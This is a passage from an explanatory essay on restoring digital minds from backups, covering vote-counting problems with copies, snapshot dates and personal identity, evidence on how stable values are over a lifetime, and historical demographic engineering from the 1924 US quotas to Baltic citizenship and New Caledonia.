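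Hanson gives reasons to expect copies to act together. He thinks emulated minds would trust their clans, the groups of copies made from the same person, more than people today trust their families or identical twins. He also thinks clans would pool their finances and negotiate over labour as a group. Large clans would discriminate against less common ones, and shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. Hanson bases this forecast on economic theory and human behaviour, and nobody has observed a clan. Identical minds could also quarrel, for instance over who gets the better jobs.

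Having more copies does not guarantee power either. In Hanson's economy, most ems earn little more than it costs to run them. In Caplan's reading, biological humans are heavily outnumbered but own the wealth and remain in charge. If the 600 A minds owned the computers, they could threaten to switch the others off. A listener who knows that a hundred speakers are copies also has less reason to treat their views as a hundred independent opinions.

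To prevent this kind of influence, a society would have to limit the copying of minds, which is the other option Bostrom and Shulman offer. They accept that this would require monitoring even privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest using digital minds as inspectors, which would report whether they had found a crime and then discard their memories of the search. Hanson agrees that regulating copies would take strong surveillance, and thinks it would be hard to manage.

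### Voting without knowing who is a copy

Lineage voting depends on accurate records of descent. Hanson expects ems to want such records, but a restorer who controls the archive could falsify them. *How to Count AIs* warns that starting a new AI instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity, and that people who might be liable for an AI's actions would prefer its origin to be hard to trace.

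Work on anonymous voting shows how much a society would lose without these records. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, looked for voting rules that would be safe even if one voter could cast several votes. He required three properties:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all the options alike.
- Participation: nobody ever does better by not voting.
- False-name-proofness: nobody ever does better by casting extra votes.

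With two options, these properties tightly restrict the voting rule. Let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins with a votes for A and b votes for B. By participation, another vote for A can never lower P. By false-name-proofness, once A has a vote, another can never raise P, because the same person might have cast both. Every vote for A after the first therefore makes no difference, and the same is true of B. So P(600, 400) equals P(1, 1), which must be one half by neutrality.

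Conitzer proved that, for any number of options, the only rules with all three properties are those that pick an option at random with some fixed probability and otherwise draw two options at random and compare them. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, the rule chooses it. If the voters disagree, even by 100 to 1, the rule flips a coin.

Copies of a mind would probably all vote the same way at first, so a voting rule might only need to prevent anyone from gaining by repeating an identical vote. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that if voters may rank the options in any order, no neutral rule that avoids chance can meet even this narrow requirement while also satisfying participation, which means that no voter does better by abstaining.

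Without neutrality, a society could keep policy A unless every mind preferred B. A single mind that preferred A could then block B, however many copies preferred it. But every mind would have a veto over change, and a restorer could still get B by leaving all the minds that preferred A in storage.

Conitzer's voters are cheating, but a copied mind may have its own claim to a vote. The mathematical problem is the same, because any rule that responds to the number of instances on each side gives someone a reason to make more instances.

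Making each extra vote expensive helps, up to a point. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) let every voter cast one vote free and charge c for each additional one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to that voter. If both sides have at least one vote, the best rule gives the larger side this probability of winning:

1/2 + c × (size of its lead), up to a maximum of 1.

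A leads by 200 in the archive, so A is certain to win if an extra vote costs at least 0.25% of the value of winning. Close results are rarer in larger electorates, and the majority's preferred option almost always wins under the rule.

The advantage mostly disappears if voters can share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer derive the best rule that is also safe against such coalitions, and it replaces the lead with a much smaller quantity. For 600 votes against 400, A's probability of winning is

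1/2 + c × (1/400 + 1/401 + … + 1/599), or about 1/2 + 0.41c.

Even if each extra vote costs a tenth of what winning is worth, A wins only 54% of the time. A lineage would be a natural coalition. A restorer might not need partners, since control of a society could be worth far more than the hardware costs. A copy that earns more than it costs to run would add a vote at no net cost.

### Minds that split and merge

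All these ways of counting assume that copies stay separate. Schwitzgebel (2015) described "fission/fusion monsters", which can divide into separate individuals and later merge into one that remembers all their lives. One of them might split into a million, claim a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merge again and keep the combined benefits. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that systems of individual rights need persons who are stable enough to be counted, and that future AI persons might deserve full rights without meeting that condition.

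Merging undermines lineage voting in particular, because a merged mind belongs to more than one lineage. If each merged mind gets a single vote, the restorer can merge the 600 A minds in pairs, which leaves 300 votes for A against 400 for B. If each merged mind instead keeps one vote for every lineage that went into it, the restorer can pair 101 A minds with 101 B minds and merge each pair. B then wins by 501 to 499 if the merged minds favour B. In both cases every original mind survives in some form, so the restorer could deny having left anybody out.

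There may be no correct number of votes for a mind that runs as many copies. If a mind splits into a hundred copies that can later merge, it might deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred or to some number in between. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel suggests that the question might have no definite answer. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that even the number of conscious subjects need not be a whole number. The philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar also ask how to count votes for a person who can fork and merge, but they leave the question open, according to *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*.

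A society could still choose a number by convention, much as it chooses a voting age. Schwitzgebel suggests avoiding the problem by making reproduction about as demanding and slow for AI persons as it is for humans, though he concedes that they might find this needlessly restrictive. These limits would also have to be in place before the catastrophe. If the archive already contains minds that can split and merge, the restorer would have to alter them or forbid them to use an ability they have always had.

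## What difference does the date of the snapshot make?

A restorer who has chosen which minds to run, and how many copies of each, must also choose a snapshot date for each copy. In a society that saves its members once a month, even the newest snapshot can be several weeks old, and a mind restored from it has lost those weeks. A mind restored from a ten-year-old snapshot has lost everything it learned since, along with the friends it made, the promises it gave and the opinions it formed.

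The restored population may also have no memory of the catastrophe. If an attack killed its victims within minutes, none of their snapshots contains any memory of it, whatever date the restorer picks. If they died at the end of a three-year war, the archive holds about 36 snapshots of each victim from the war years, and the restorer can choose whether the new population will remember the war.

### Restored from March, from youth or from childhood

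Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with ordinary human emotions who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident and a week later is restored in a new body from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her companion tells her what she missed, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her to a video game character who loses some progress and returns to a save point. He thinks this is so unlike ordinary death that it needs another word.

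He then supposes the backup is older. If Shriya had been unable to afford one for ten years, she would come back as she was at 25 instead of 35. If her last backup was made when she was five, the restored child would probably grow up into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like a death. He concludes that death and being the same person would both become matters of degree.

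Laws and customs mostly treat personal identity as all or nothing. Suppose Shriya is restored from a backup made before July, when she promised to give lectures in China. She keeps her possessions, but she doesn't remember promising and dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, perhaps not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it restores her as a child. He is also unsure whether killing her would be murder if she had a ten-day-old backup, or whether firefighters should save two ordinary humans before two AI people whose backups are seven months old.

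Crimes are even harder to deal with, because if the original Shriya committed a crime in July, the Shriya restored from the March backup can argue that somebody else did it. If that backup had been put into a second body immediately, the second Shriya would not be guilty of what the first did in July, and the actual case differs only in the delay. One reader objected in a comment that this would let people commit crimes and then escape punishment by reverting to a backup. The objection is serious after an attack on a whole society, because an attacker who was also a digital mind could restart itself from the week before and truthfully say that it did not remember planning the attack.

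### Psychological connectedness

The idea that survival has degrees owes most to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he used the term psychological connectedness for the direct links between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an old intention or still holding an old belief. There can be many of these links or few, so connectedness comes in degrees. Psychological continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being five, but the chain can still run back to that age through her sixties, forties and teens.

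*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes Parfit's view of a person who splits in two. Neither half is identical to the original, but each stands in a relation to it that Parfit thought was what matters in survival. Restoring an old snapshot produces a similar split. The restored Shriya and the Shriya who jumped in August both descend from the Shriya of March, and neither descends from the other. The March Shriya therefore has a full successor, but the August Shriya survives only to the extent that she was still like her March self, so Alaleh has something to mourn even though Shriya is sitting in front of her.

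Many philosophers reject this approach. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professionals in which 34% leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. Chalmers is more sympathetic to the psychological view than the biological one, but finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees. He points out that if replacing a brain bit by bit gradually kills its owner, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too. Snapshots raise a similar worry, since a person of 35 has also lost many of the links to the person of 25.

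### How much values change in a lifetime

How many minds a restorer could backdate depends on how often people change their values. Nobody has data on digital minds, but long-term studies of humans give some idea. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The participants, aged 16 to 84 at the start, rated the importance of nine values, such as security, power and hedonism. For each value, the researchers ranked everybody by their answers and calculated the correlation between the first ranking and the last. A correlation of 1 would mean that everybody kept their place, and 0 would mean that the first ranking didn't help predict the last. The average was 0.44. It was lowest among Millennials, at 0.34, and highest among baby boomers, at 0.47.

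These numbers seem to show people changing a great deal, but the average correlation between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, was only 0.53. Most of the drop in correlation therefore appeared within one to three years, and the rest of the twelve years added little. Real changes in values would tend to accumulate, so much of the early drop is probably noise, such as people answering the same question differently on different days. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found much more stability in 270 people aged 20 to 28 (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). Their correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, although young adults ought to be the least settled. The two studies differ in their samples, and perhaps in how precisely they measured values.

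*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) describes two rival accounts of how a society's opinions change. In one, people revise their views when they learn something new. In the other, adults hardly change their views, and society changes because new generations replace old ones. If the second account is right, restoring a person from a snapshot taken ten years earlier would usually produce someone with much the same opinions.

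Average values shift with age. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and used a representative German sample of 19,566 people covering 26 years. Values kept changing up to age 40, though more slowly than in youth. People came to care more about others, security and tradition, and less about status and success. The Dutch data show a similar slowdown, with Millennials changing most and the oldest generation not changing on average.

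Few studies last this long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* says that only the Dutch and German projects take a true lifespan approach to adult values.

Political loyalties seem at least as durable as these broader values. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, used data on 1,272 Americans who reported their party and ideology four times between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. Both were highly stable. The participants were not typical Americans, because the long-running study had recruited them as children for their high intelligence scores. But Henry and Sears (2009) also describe party identification as among the most stable attitudes in surveys that follow the same people, though not completely fixed.

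It is less clear whether people grow more conservative with age. Gayman (2019), in *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, reports that Kevin Smith, John Hibbing and Johnathan Peterson found little support for this idea in a panel of American parents and their children. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* finds that people become more conservative until about 45. That result comes from surveys of different people each time between 1974 and 2018, so it describes whole generations and cannot show how any one person changed.

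Digital minds may not follow the human pattern. Leijen and colleagues list three possible sources of value change in adults: social upheaval, events such as marriage or retirement, and physical decline. A digital mind might not decline physically. It might also run many times faster than a human brain, in which case a year-old snapshot could be missing decades of experience.

### What a restorer could do with old opinions

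The archive of 600 A minds and 400 B minds shows what these correlations would mean for a restorer. The restorer needs to find 101 A minds that used to favour B. Suppose the split was also 60 to 40 twelve years ago. If old opinions were no guide to present ones, 40% of the 600 A minds, or 240, would once have favoured B. If the correlation between old and present opinions is r, the number falls to

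240 × (1 − r).

If r is 0.44, as in the Dutch study, there are 134 former B supporters, which is more than enough. But if all the disagreement between one Dutch survey and the next were noise, the true correlation over twelve years would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. Only 41 A minds would then have changed sides, and the restorer would have far too few. The restorer would have just enough at a correlation of about 0.58. These correlations are for general values, and opinions about a particular policy may be less stable.

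The restorer can also search more than one date. A mind that favoured B only for three months, during an election campaign, can be restored as a supporter of B from any of three monthly snapshots. More minds have therefore favoured B at some point than favoured it on any one day.

In this example, going back twelve years for everybody would change nothing. Just as many B minds used to favour A, so the total would still be 600 to 400. A restorer gains from such changes only by picking different dates for different minds. A single date for everybody shifts the result when the whole society has moved. In the survey data that Vogl and Freese used, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 2004, but only a minority did by 2018. Restoring all the adults of 2004 as they then were would bring back the majority against it. (Governments have also used past dates to decide who belongs to an electorate,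 without changing anybody's opinions.)

### What a society would fail to learn

A society restored from before a war would not know how the war started or how the enemy got in. Records could supply much of this information, as Alaleh does for Shriya. Living through a war may also change how people behave in ways that a history lesson might not.

Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed data from 16 studies of people exposed to war violence. Most of the wars were civil wars, in countries such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal. On a combined index of cooperation, people with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher than people with less, enough to move an average person only to about the 53rd percentile. In experimental games, such as dividing money with an anonymous partner, the effect was 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations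 when the partner belonged to the player's own group, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. When the partner was an outsider, the effect was 0.04 and could have been due to chance. War exposure had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted others.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sierra Leone. In a survey of more than 10,000 households there, 44% of respondents said a member of their household had been killed in the civil war. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. Another study found that, eight years after the violence, victims were 23 points less selfish than non-victims towards people from their own village, but treated people from distant villages no differently. Across all the studies, the effect did not fade over time.

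Almost everybody in these countries knew about the war, including the people it had harmed least. The studies therefore come close to comparing people who experienced violence with people who had only heard about it. A mind that remembers a catastrophe differs in the same way from one that has only been told about it. The studies' comparison is imperfect because few people in Sierra Leone escaped violence entirely, so even the less exposed had usually experienced some.

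The results might also have arisen without anyone changing. Attackers may have targeted leading families, who were already more cooperative. If the least cooperative people were more likely to die or leave for good, those who remained would look more cooperative. In the Price equation, that would be a selection effect that looks like a within-lineage effect. Bauer and colleagues found similar results across studies that handled these problems differently, but they accept that no method removes the problems entirely. They also cannot estimate war's effect on a whole society, because there is no matching society without the war to compare it with.

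Losing these changes might not be bad. Bauer and colleagues warn that people who become more cooperative only within their own group could harden social divisions and help restart the violence. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought each other, people exposed to violence tended to trust others in their village less. A population restored from backups made before such a war would not have these grievances, but it would include everyone who was about to start the war, with the opinions they held at the time.

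After a sudden attack, only the few minds that survived would remember it. If they reacted as the war victims did, they might cooperate more with each other than with everyone else, though this is speculation. A restorer who wanted to prevent that could also return the survivors to a snapshot from before the attack, so that nobody would remember it.

### Reasons to go back further, and reasons for suspicion

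Sometimes the newest snapshot is the wrong one. The file may be damaged, or an attacker may have altered the mind before the backup service saved it. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram the goals of digital minds directly. Such an attack could go unnoticed for months, and every backup made in that time would preserve the altered goals. Administrators recovering office computers from malware have the same problem, so they look for the last backup made before the intrusion.

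Trauma is a less certain reason to choose an earlier snapshot. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya becomes severely depressed and ends her life, hoping that a third Shriya, restored from before the depression, will do better. He asks whether this is suicide. Shriya chooses for herself, but a restorer might make that choice for a whole population after a long war. Bauer and colleagues note that most victims of war recover from their distress in time, though an important minority have symptoms for years or for life. Going back to before the war would spare that minority, but it would also take years of life from everybody who would have recovered.

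A restorer with political motives can give the same reasons. Suppose a mind supported the government for years and turned against it last spring. The restorer can restore it from a snapshot taken the previous winter and explain that enemy propaganda had corrupted the later version. That explanation might be true, and persuasion can be hard to tell from manipulation, especially for people who lost the argument. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about manipulation by governments, and list coercing minds into loyalty among the dangers of easy mental modification.

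Minds restored from older snapshots are not generally more obedient, at least if digital minds resemble humans. In the Dutch study, how much people valued conformity changed little as they aged. The Germans came to value security and tradition more, so their younger selves would probably have been harder to govern. A restorer who wants compliant minds therefore has to look for the right date in each life, and the dates chosen are evidence of what the restorer was doing. If an intruder got into the system on 3 March, for example, there is a good reason to restore every mind the intruder could reach from February's snapshots, but not to restore the leader of the opposition from a snapshot taken six years ago.

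### Which self should decide?

Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state of a mind see the effects of a mental modification and then approve or veto it. They do not argue for this at length, but its appeal follows from another of their concerns, that a change of motives can be self-perpetuating. Someone altered to be devoted to a cause will usually want to stay devoted, so asking whether they are happy with the alteration is a poor test. The earlier self had different motives, so it can judge the change from outside.

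But the earlier self is also biased, because it wants to keep its values. Suppose a man cares only about his career at 20 and, at 40, would give it up for his children. The 20-year-old might veto the change without ever having met the children. Bostrom and Shulman partly deal with this by letting the earlier self see the effects before deciding. But a short look may not teach him why his later self feels as he does. If he spends years finding out, he will change too, and the verdict will come from someone who is neither the 20-year-old nor the 40-year-old.

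A restorer could also exploit the number of snapshots available. Ten years of monthly saves contain 120 earlier selves, and the restorer could question them all in private, then appoint as judge one that gave the desired answer. The restorer could even restart the same snapshot repeatedly, presenting the evidence differently each time, until it agreed. To prevent this, somebody would have to fix the date of the snapshot and the evidence shown to it before anybody knew the verdict.

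The veto would also be too strong if it covered every change of mind, since people could then never outgrow what they believed at 20. Bostrom and Shulman propose it only for mental modifications. When a person's values have changed through experience and argument, the later self has the better claim to speak for them, because it knows most of what the earlier self knew and also what happened next. The earlier self has the better claim when there is independent evidence that somebody tampered with the later one. A long propaganda campaign falls between these cases, and neither self can be trusted to judge which case the campaign resembles more.

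A restorer who is unsure which snapshot to use can still keep the choice reversible. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that might remove the will to reverse them. Starting a mind from an old snapshot can be such a change, because the restored mind has never held the later opinions and may not want to adopt them. Deleting the newer snapshot would leave only the earlier self to consult, while keeping it takes only storage space and would let someone run it later to ask for its views.

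## How have governments chosen who makes up a population?

Many governments have tried to decide who would live in a region, join a nation or vote in its elections, though none has done so by restoring people from backups. Scholars call this demographic engineering. McNamee and Zhang (2019), in *Demographic Engineering and International Conflict*, define it as a state resettling or expelling people to change the ethnic or national make-up of a region. Bookman, in *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power*, uses the term more broadly, to include encouraging one group to have more children and changing how a census counts people.

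According to Bookman, a larger ethnic group usually gets more political representation, more public jobs and a larger share of scarce resources. Boycotting a census can also help a group. Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia did this, which allowed them to claim to be more numerous than the official figures indicated.

### Hard and soft methods

Morland, in *Demographic Engineering*, separates hard methods from soft ones. Hard methods create, move or destroy people, and range from encouraging births to genocide. Morland's examples include Sri Lanka's removal of Tamils of Indian origin. Soft methods leave people where they are but move a political border or redefine a group, so the same people count differently. The partition of Ireland, for example, gave Protestants a majority in the new Northern Ireland.

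In *"Right-Peopling" the state*, Muller-Crepon (2024) used data on European ethnic groups since 1886 and found that ethnic cleansing increased states' ethnic homogeneity almost as much as border changes did.

By this classification, a restorer who leaves minds in storage or runs extra copies uses hard methods. A rule that all the instances in a lineage share one vote would be soft, because it changes how instances count but not which ones exist. Backdating has no real historical equivalent, since no government has been able to replace its citizens with their younger selves.

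Soviet policy resembled selective restoration in one respect, which is that the government let some deported nationalities return home before others. During the Second World War, Stalin's government deported whole nationalities to Central Asia and Siberia, including the Chechens, Ingush, Crimean Tatars and Volga Germans. In 1957 his successors let the Chechens and Ingush return and restored their republic, but kept the Crimean Tatars and Volga Germans away for decades longer. Marsili (2026), in *From deportations to "frozen conflicts"*, treats the selective return as part of the same policy as the deportations, and argues that together they created rival claims to land that contributed to wars after 1991. Marsili chose cases where the deportations had visible consequences, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often such policies lead to war.

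### China and the Soviet Union after 1959

Governments often weaken a rival by supporting rebels among a minority inside the rival's borders. McNamee and Zhang argue that a state under this threat will try to secure its frontier by expelling the minority it suspects and settling members of its own majority there. They expect it to concentrate on borders with a hostile power, especially where no mountains or large bodies of water make crossing difficult. They also expect it to target minorities whose ethnic kin govern the hostile power and to mostly leave other minorities alone.

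They tested these predictions on the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union from 1959 to 1982. The two communist governments fell out over ideology, nuclear weapons and relations with other countries, and much less over their border, so the researchers could treat the break as a sudden outside shock to the border regions.

McNamee and Zhang used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the four provinces that bordered the Soviet Union changed after 1959, subtracted the change in the other 25, and attributed the remainder to the border. They subtracted the second change because much else happened in China in those years, including a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and provinces far from the border went through many of the same events. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the quarrel. Nobody can observe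 that directly, but the trends were similar before 1959.

In the simplest calculation, official migration into provinces away from the border rose by about 7% during the quarrel. Migration into the border provinces rose by about 15% more than that. Each border province gained an estimated 350,000 to 416,000 additional people, depending on which factors the researchers controlled for. The average border province had about 10 million people in 1958, so this was an increase of roughly 4%.

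The effect on ethnic make-up was larger. Between the censuses of 1953 and 1982, the percentage of Han Chinese, the country's majority group, grew by 37% to 42% more in the border provinces than elsewhere. In Xinjiang, in the far west, the non-Han share fell from 93% to just over 59%, then rose to 62% by 1990, after the quarrel had ended and mass settlement had stopped. This reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that the state was just getting better at settling remote places.

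Within Xinjiang, settlers went mainly to counties where Russians lived and where the border crossed open pasture instead of mountains. In counties along the open stretch, the Han share rose by about 14%, twice the average for the province. Areas where China and the Soviet Union formally disputed the border received no more settlers than other areas. The average county lost 108 Russians, or 47% of those who lived there before the break. Kazakhs and Uyghurs also had kin across the border, but those kin did not govern the Soviet Union, and the researchers found no similar fall in the number of Kazakhs and Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When about 75,000 Kazakhs and Uyghurs fled to the Soviet Union in 1962, China sealed the border to keep the rest in.

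The Soviet government seems to have done much the same. Each of the four Far Eastern regions bordering China gained an estimated 157,000 to 240,000 ethnic Russians, while the regions' small Chinese population fell by about 35%.

The evidence is best for the Chinese provinces, which have yearly figures from before and after 1959, although these leave out soldiers and unofficial migrants. The county figures for Xinjiang have a gap between 1953 and 1962, so they cannot show whether a change began just after the Sino-Soviet split or some years before it. The Soviet figures come from only five censuses in fifty years, and McNamee and Zhang accept that they cannot definitively attribute the changes in those figures to the split.

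Both governments wanted control of territory and inhabitants they could trust. Changing what the population valued was at most a means to that end. Chinese officials could not observe loyalty, so they used ethnicity as a substitute. McNamee and Zhang argue that winning over the existing inhabitants would have taken too long for a government facing an immediate threat. About 80% of the Han who moved to Xinjiang under Mao joined units of a paramilitary farming corps, which had its own schools and clinics and lived almost entirely apart from the local people, so they would have been poorly placed to spread new values. Ferrara, writing about ethnic cleansing more generally, also warns against explaining it only by a desire for homogeneity, because states have often acted out of concern for their security. McNamee and Zhang did not measure whether a population's values change along with its make-up.

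A restorer who feared a second attack would have similar motives, and might judge a person's loyalty by their lineage or former employer. Unlike Chinese officials, the restorer could also run a mind in private and question it before deciding whether to restore it.

### The US Immigration Act of 1924

Someone who restores minds from old snapshots chooses which past version of a population to bring back. The closest historical precedent is the choice of a baseline date, a past date used to decide who counts as a member of a population. The US Congress used one to restrict immigration.

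A 1921 US law capped yearly immigration from each country outside the Americas at 3% of the number of people from that country who were living in the United States at the 1910 census. The Immigration Act of 1924 lowered the rate to 2% and used the 1890 census instead, which was taken before most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived. By 1924, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Immigration Act of 1924 (The Johnson-Reed Act)*, nobody in Congress questioned whether to have quotas, and members debated how to adjust them.

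History Matters' *Who Was Shut Out?* lists the U.S. immigration quotas based on the 1890 census. The Migration Policy Institute's *A Century Later, Restrictive 1924 U.S. Immigration Law Has Reverberations* gives the quotas that came before them and the ones that replaced them in 1929.

| Country | 1921 law: 3% of 1910 count | 1924 law: 2% of 1890 count | From 1929: ancestry of 1920 population |
|---|---|---|---|
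| Great Britain and Ireland | 77,342 | 62,574 | 83,574 |
| Germany | 67,607 | 51,227 | about 26,000 |
| Italy | 42,057 | 3,845 | 5,802 |
| Poland | 31,146 | 5,982 | 6,524 |
| Russia | 24,405 | 2,248 | 2,784 |

The change of census year mattered more than the cut in the rate. If Congress had cut the rate to 2% and kept the 1910 census, every quota would have shrunk by a third, leaving Italy with about 28,000 places and Germany with about 45,000. Using the older census instead gave Italy 3,845 and Germany 51,227. Southern and eastern Europe's share of all places fell from 41% to 11%.

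Ngai (1999) recounts in *The Architecture of Race in American Immigration Law* that nativist groups had lobbied to base the quotas on the 1890 census. Many of them believed that southern and eastern Europeans were biologically inferior. Senator David Reed, one of the law's two main sponsors, was open about its purpose, writing in *The New York Times* that the composition of the population would stop changing as it had since 1885 and that the country would become "a more homogeneous nation". Supporters also called the result fair. A speech in the encyclopedia entry *Immigration Act of 1924* defended favouring north-western Europe on the grounds that 75% of Americans had their origins there.

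Robert Clancy, a Republican congressman from Detroit, answered that Congress was deliberately using an old census to target the peoples of southern and eastern Europe. In his speech, which History Matters reprints in *An "Un-American Bill"*, he pointed out that earlier Americans had abused Irish and German immigrants in the same terms. He also cited the many Italian and Polish Americans who had fought in the First World War. They were living in the country in 1924, but the 1890 census left out anyone who arrived later.

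Reed and John Trevor, a restrictionist ally, answered the charge that the census was out of date by arguing that counting only immigrants discriminated against Americans born in the country. The 1924 act therefore provided for a later switch to quotas based on the ancestry of the whole population in 1920. Although the new base year was thirty years later, southern and eastern Europe's share of the quotas rose only to 14%, because the new count included the descendants of everyone who had come from Britain since colonial times. A restorer could similarly agree to use a recent snapshot date and still get the old result by changing who is counted.

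Congress excluded the descendants of slaves, Native Americans, people of Asian descent, and immigrants from the Americas and their descendants from the new count. About 9% of the population in 1920 had African ancestry, but African countries got less than 1% of the quotas.

German, Irish and Scandinavian Americans, whose countries of origin received large quotas under the 1890 census, attacked the new method. In a Senate hearing, *National origins provision of immigration law*, one speaker defended the 1890 figures because calculating quotas from them was "simply a mathematical problem". The complaint about accuracy was justified, since the 1790 census had not recorded ancestry and the official in charge of the calculation could say only that it was about as close as anyone could get. Supporters of the new method replied that groups were defending 1890 because more of their people happened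 to be immigrants in that year than in any other census year. A restorer might likewise choose a date because it has the most complete set of backups, and any group that benefited from that date would have reason to support the choice.

Immigration fell from nearly 707,000 in 1924 to 294,000 in 1925. The Migration Policy Institute cites an estimate of 78 applicants for every place open to southern and eastern Europeans, compared with three for north-western Europeans. In the 1930s the national-origins quotas helped to keep out Jews trying to escape the Nazis. Immigrants' share of the population fell from 11.6% in 1930 to 4.7% in 1970, though the Depression and the Second World War were partly responsible. Congress abolished the quotas in 1965.

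Congress also kept an old baseline by failing to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives, which the Constitution requires after each census. *Back to the Future?* (Riley, Emigh and Ahmed, 2019) describes how this failure lasted throughout the 1920s. The seats continued to reflect the population of 1910, which put the growing cities at a disadvantage.

The immigration quotas limited who could join the American population but did not remove anyone already in it, and Italian Americans who were citizens kept their votes. A restorer's baseline date, by contrast, would apply to the whole population at once.

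### Citizenship in Estonia and Latvia

Estonia and Latvia used a baseline date to decide who was already a citizen. The Soviet Union occupied both countries in June 1940 and annexed them two months later. Over the next fifty years, war, deportation and flight removed many of the original inhabitants, and large numbers of Russians and other Soviet citizens moved in. Ethnic Estonians fell from 88% of Estonia's population in 1934 to under 62% in 1989, and ethnic Latvians fell from about three quarters of Latvia's population to 52%.

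After Estonia and Latvia regained independence in 1991, their legislatures recognised as citizens those who had been citizens in June 1940 and their descendants. Most other residents had to apply for citizenship and pass a language test. The rule left about a third of Estonia's residents, nearly 500,000 people, without Estonian citizenship, and nearly 30% of Latvia's, about 700,000 people, without Latvian citizenship. These residents could not vote in national elections.

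Neither country excluded Russians by name, and Russians whose families had been citizens before the occupation qualified for citizenship. But most people who had arrived since 1940 were Russian speakers, so the date had much the same effect as an ethnic rule. In June 1992 Estonia's citizens narrowly voted against letting people who had already applied for citizenship take part in the coming parliamentary election. That September they elected a parliament with no ethnic Russian members.

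The Estonian and Latvian governments said they were restoring a citizenry, not selecting one. They argued that the Soviet occupation had been illegal, so the pre-war states had never legally ceased to exist, and settling there under Soviet rule could not have made anyone a citizen. The Russian government and many of the residents who were not recognized as citizens objected that people had moved legally within what was then one country. Some had been born in Estonia or Latvia and had never lived anywhere else. Many had voted in the independence referendums of March 1991, some of them for independence.

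Lithuania had also lost its independence in 1940, but it offered citizenship to nearly all its permanent residents in 1989. Lithuanians made up about 80% of the population, so they risked less by including everyone. All three Baltic countries could make the legal argument about the occupation, but it did not require any of them to use the 1940 date.

The excluded groups have shrunk as people became citizens, emigrated, took Russian citizenship or died. By the mid-2020s, people without any citizenship made up about 5% of Estonia's population, and Latvia's non-citizens about 9%. Estonia had let non-citizens vote in local elections since 1993, but in 2025 it amended its constitution to end this right. Stateless residents voted for the last time that October.

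A restorer could make a similar argument for returning a population to its state on the day before an attack. If the attacker had replaced half the population with its own minds, restoring the previous members would undo the attacker's selection. The argument gets weaker the longer the restorer waits. After fifty years, the replacements would include many minds that had nothing to do with the attack and had lived nowhere else.

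### New Caledonia and Western Sahara

In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, a baseline date was meant to limit the effects of earlier efforts to change the population's makeup. Immigration had made the indigenous Kanak a minority, partly by design. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that the Kanak would eventually demand independence unless people from outside the Pacific became the majority, and he called for more immigration.

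In 1998 the French government and leaders on both sides of New Caledonia's independence question signed the Nouméa Accord, which restricted voting in provincial elections to people who had lived in the territory for at least ten years. The signatories disagreed about whether people who arrived after 1998 could ever qualify. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 1999 that they could. A constitutional amendment reversed this in 2007, so that only people who had been living in the territory by November 1998, and the children of eligible voters, could qualify.

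A frozen electoral roll excludes more people every year. In 1999, about 7.5% of New Caledonia's registered voters could not vote in provincial elections. By 2023 the figure was 19%, or more than 42,000 people, including adults born in the territory to parents who had arrived too late to qualify. Supporters considered the freeze a condition of decolonisation, because new arrivals would otherwise outvote the Kanak on their own future. Opponents said it denied equal suffrage to people who had spent most or all of their lives there.

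In 2024 the French government tried to extend the vote in New Caledonia's provincial elections to everyone born in the territory and everyone who had lived there for ten years, which would have added about 25,000 voters. Many Kanak saw this as a return to the policy that had made them a minority. Rioting broke out on 13 May, as the National Assembly debated the bill. Fourteen people died, the damage exceeded two billion euros, and the government abandoned the plan. A broader agreement on the territory's future, signed in July 2025, did not settle the dispute because the main pro-independence alliance rejected it.

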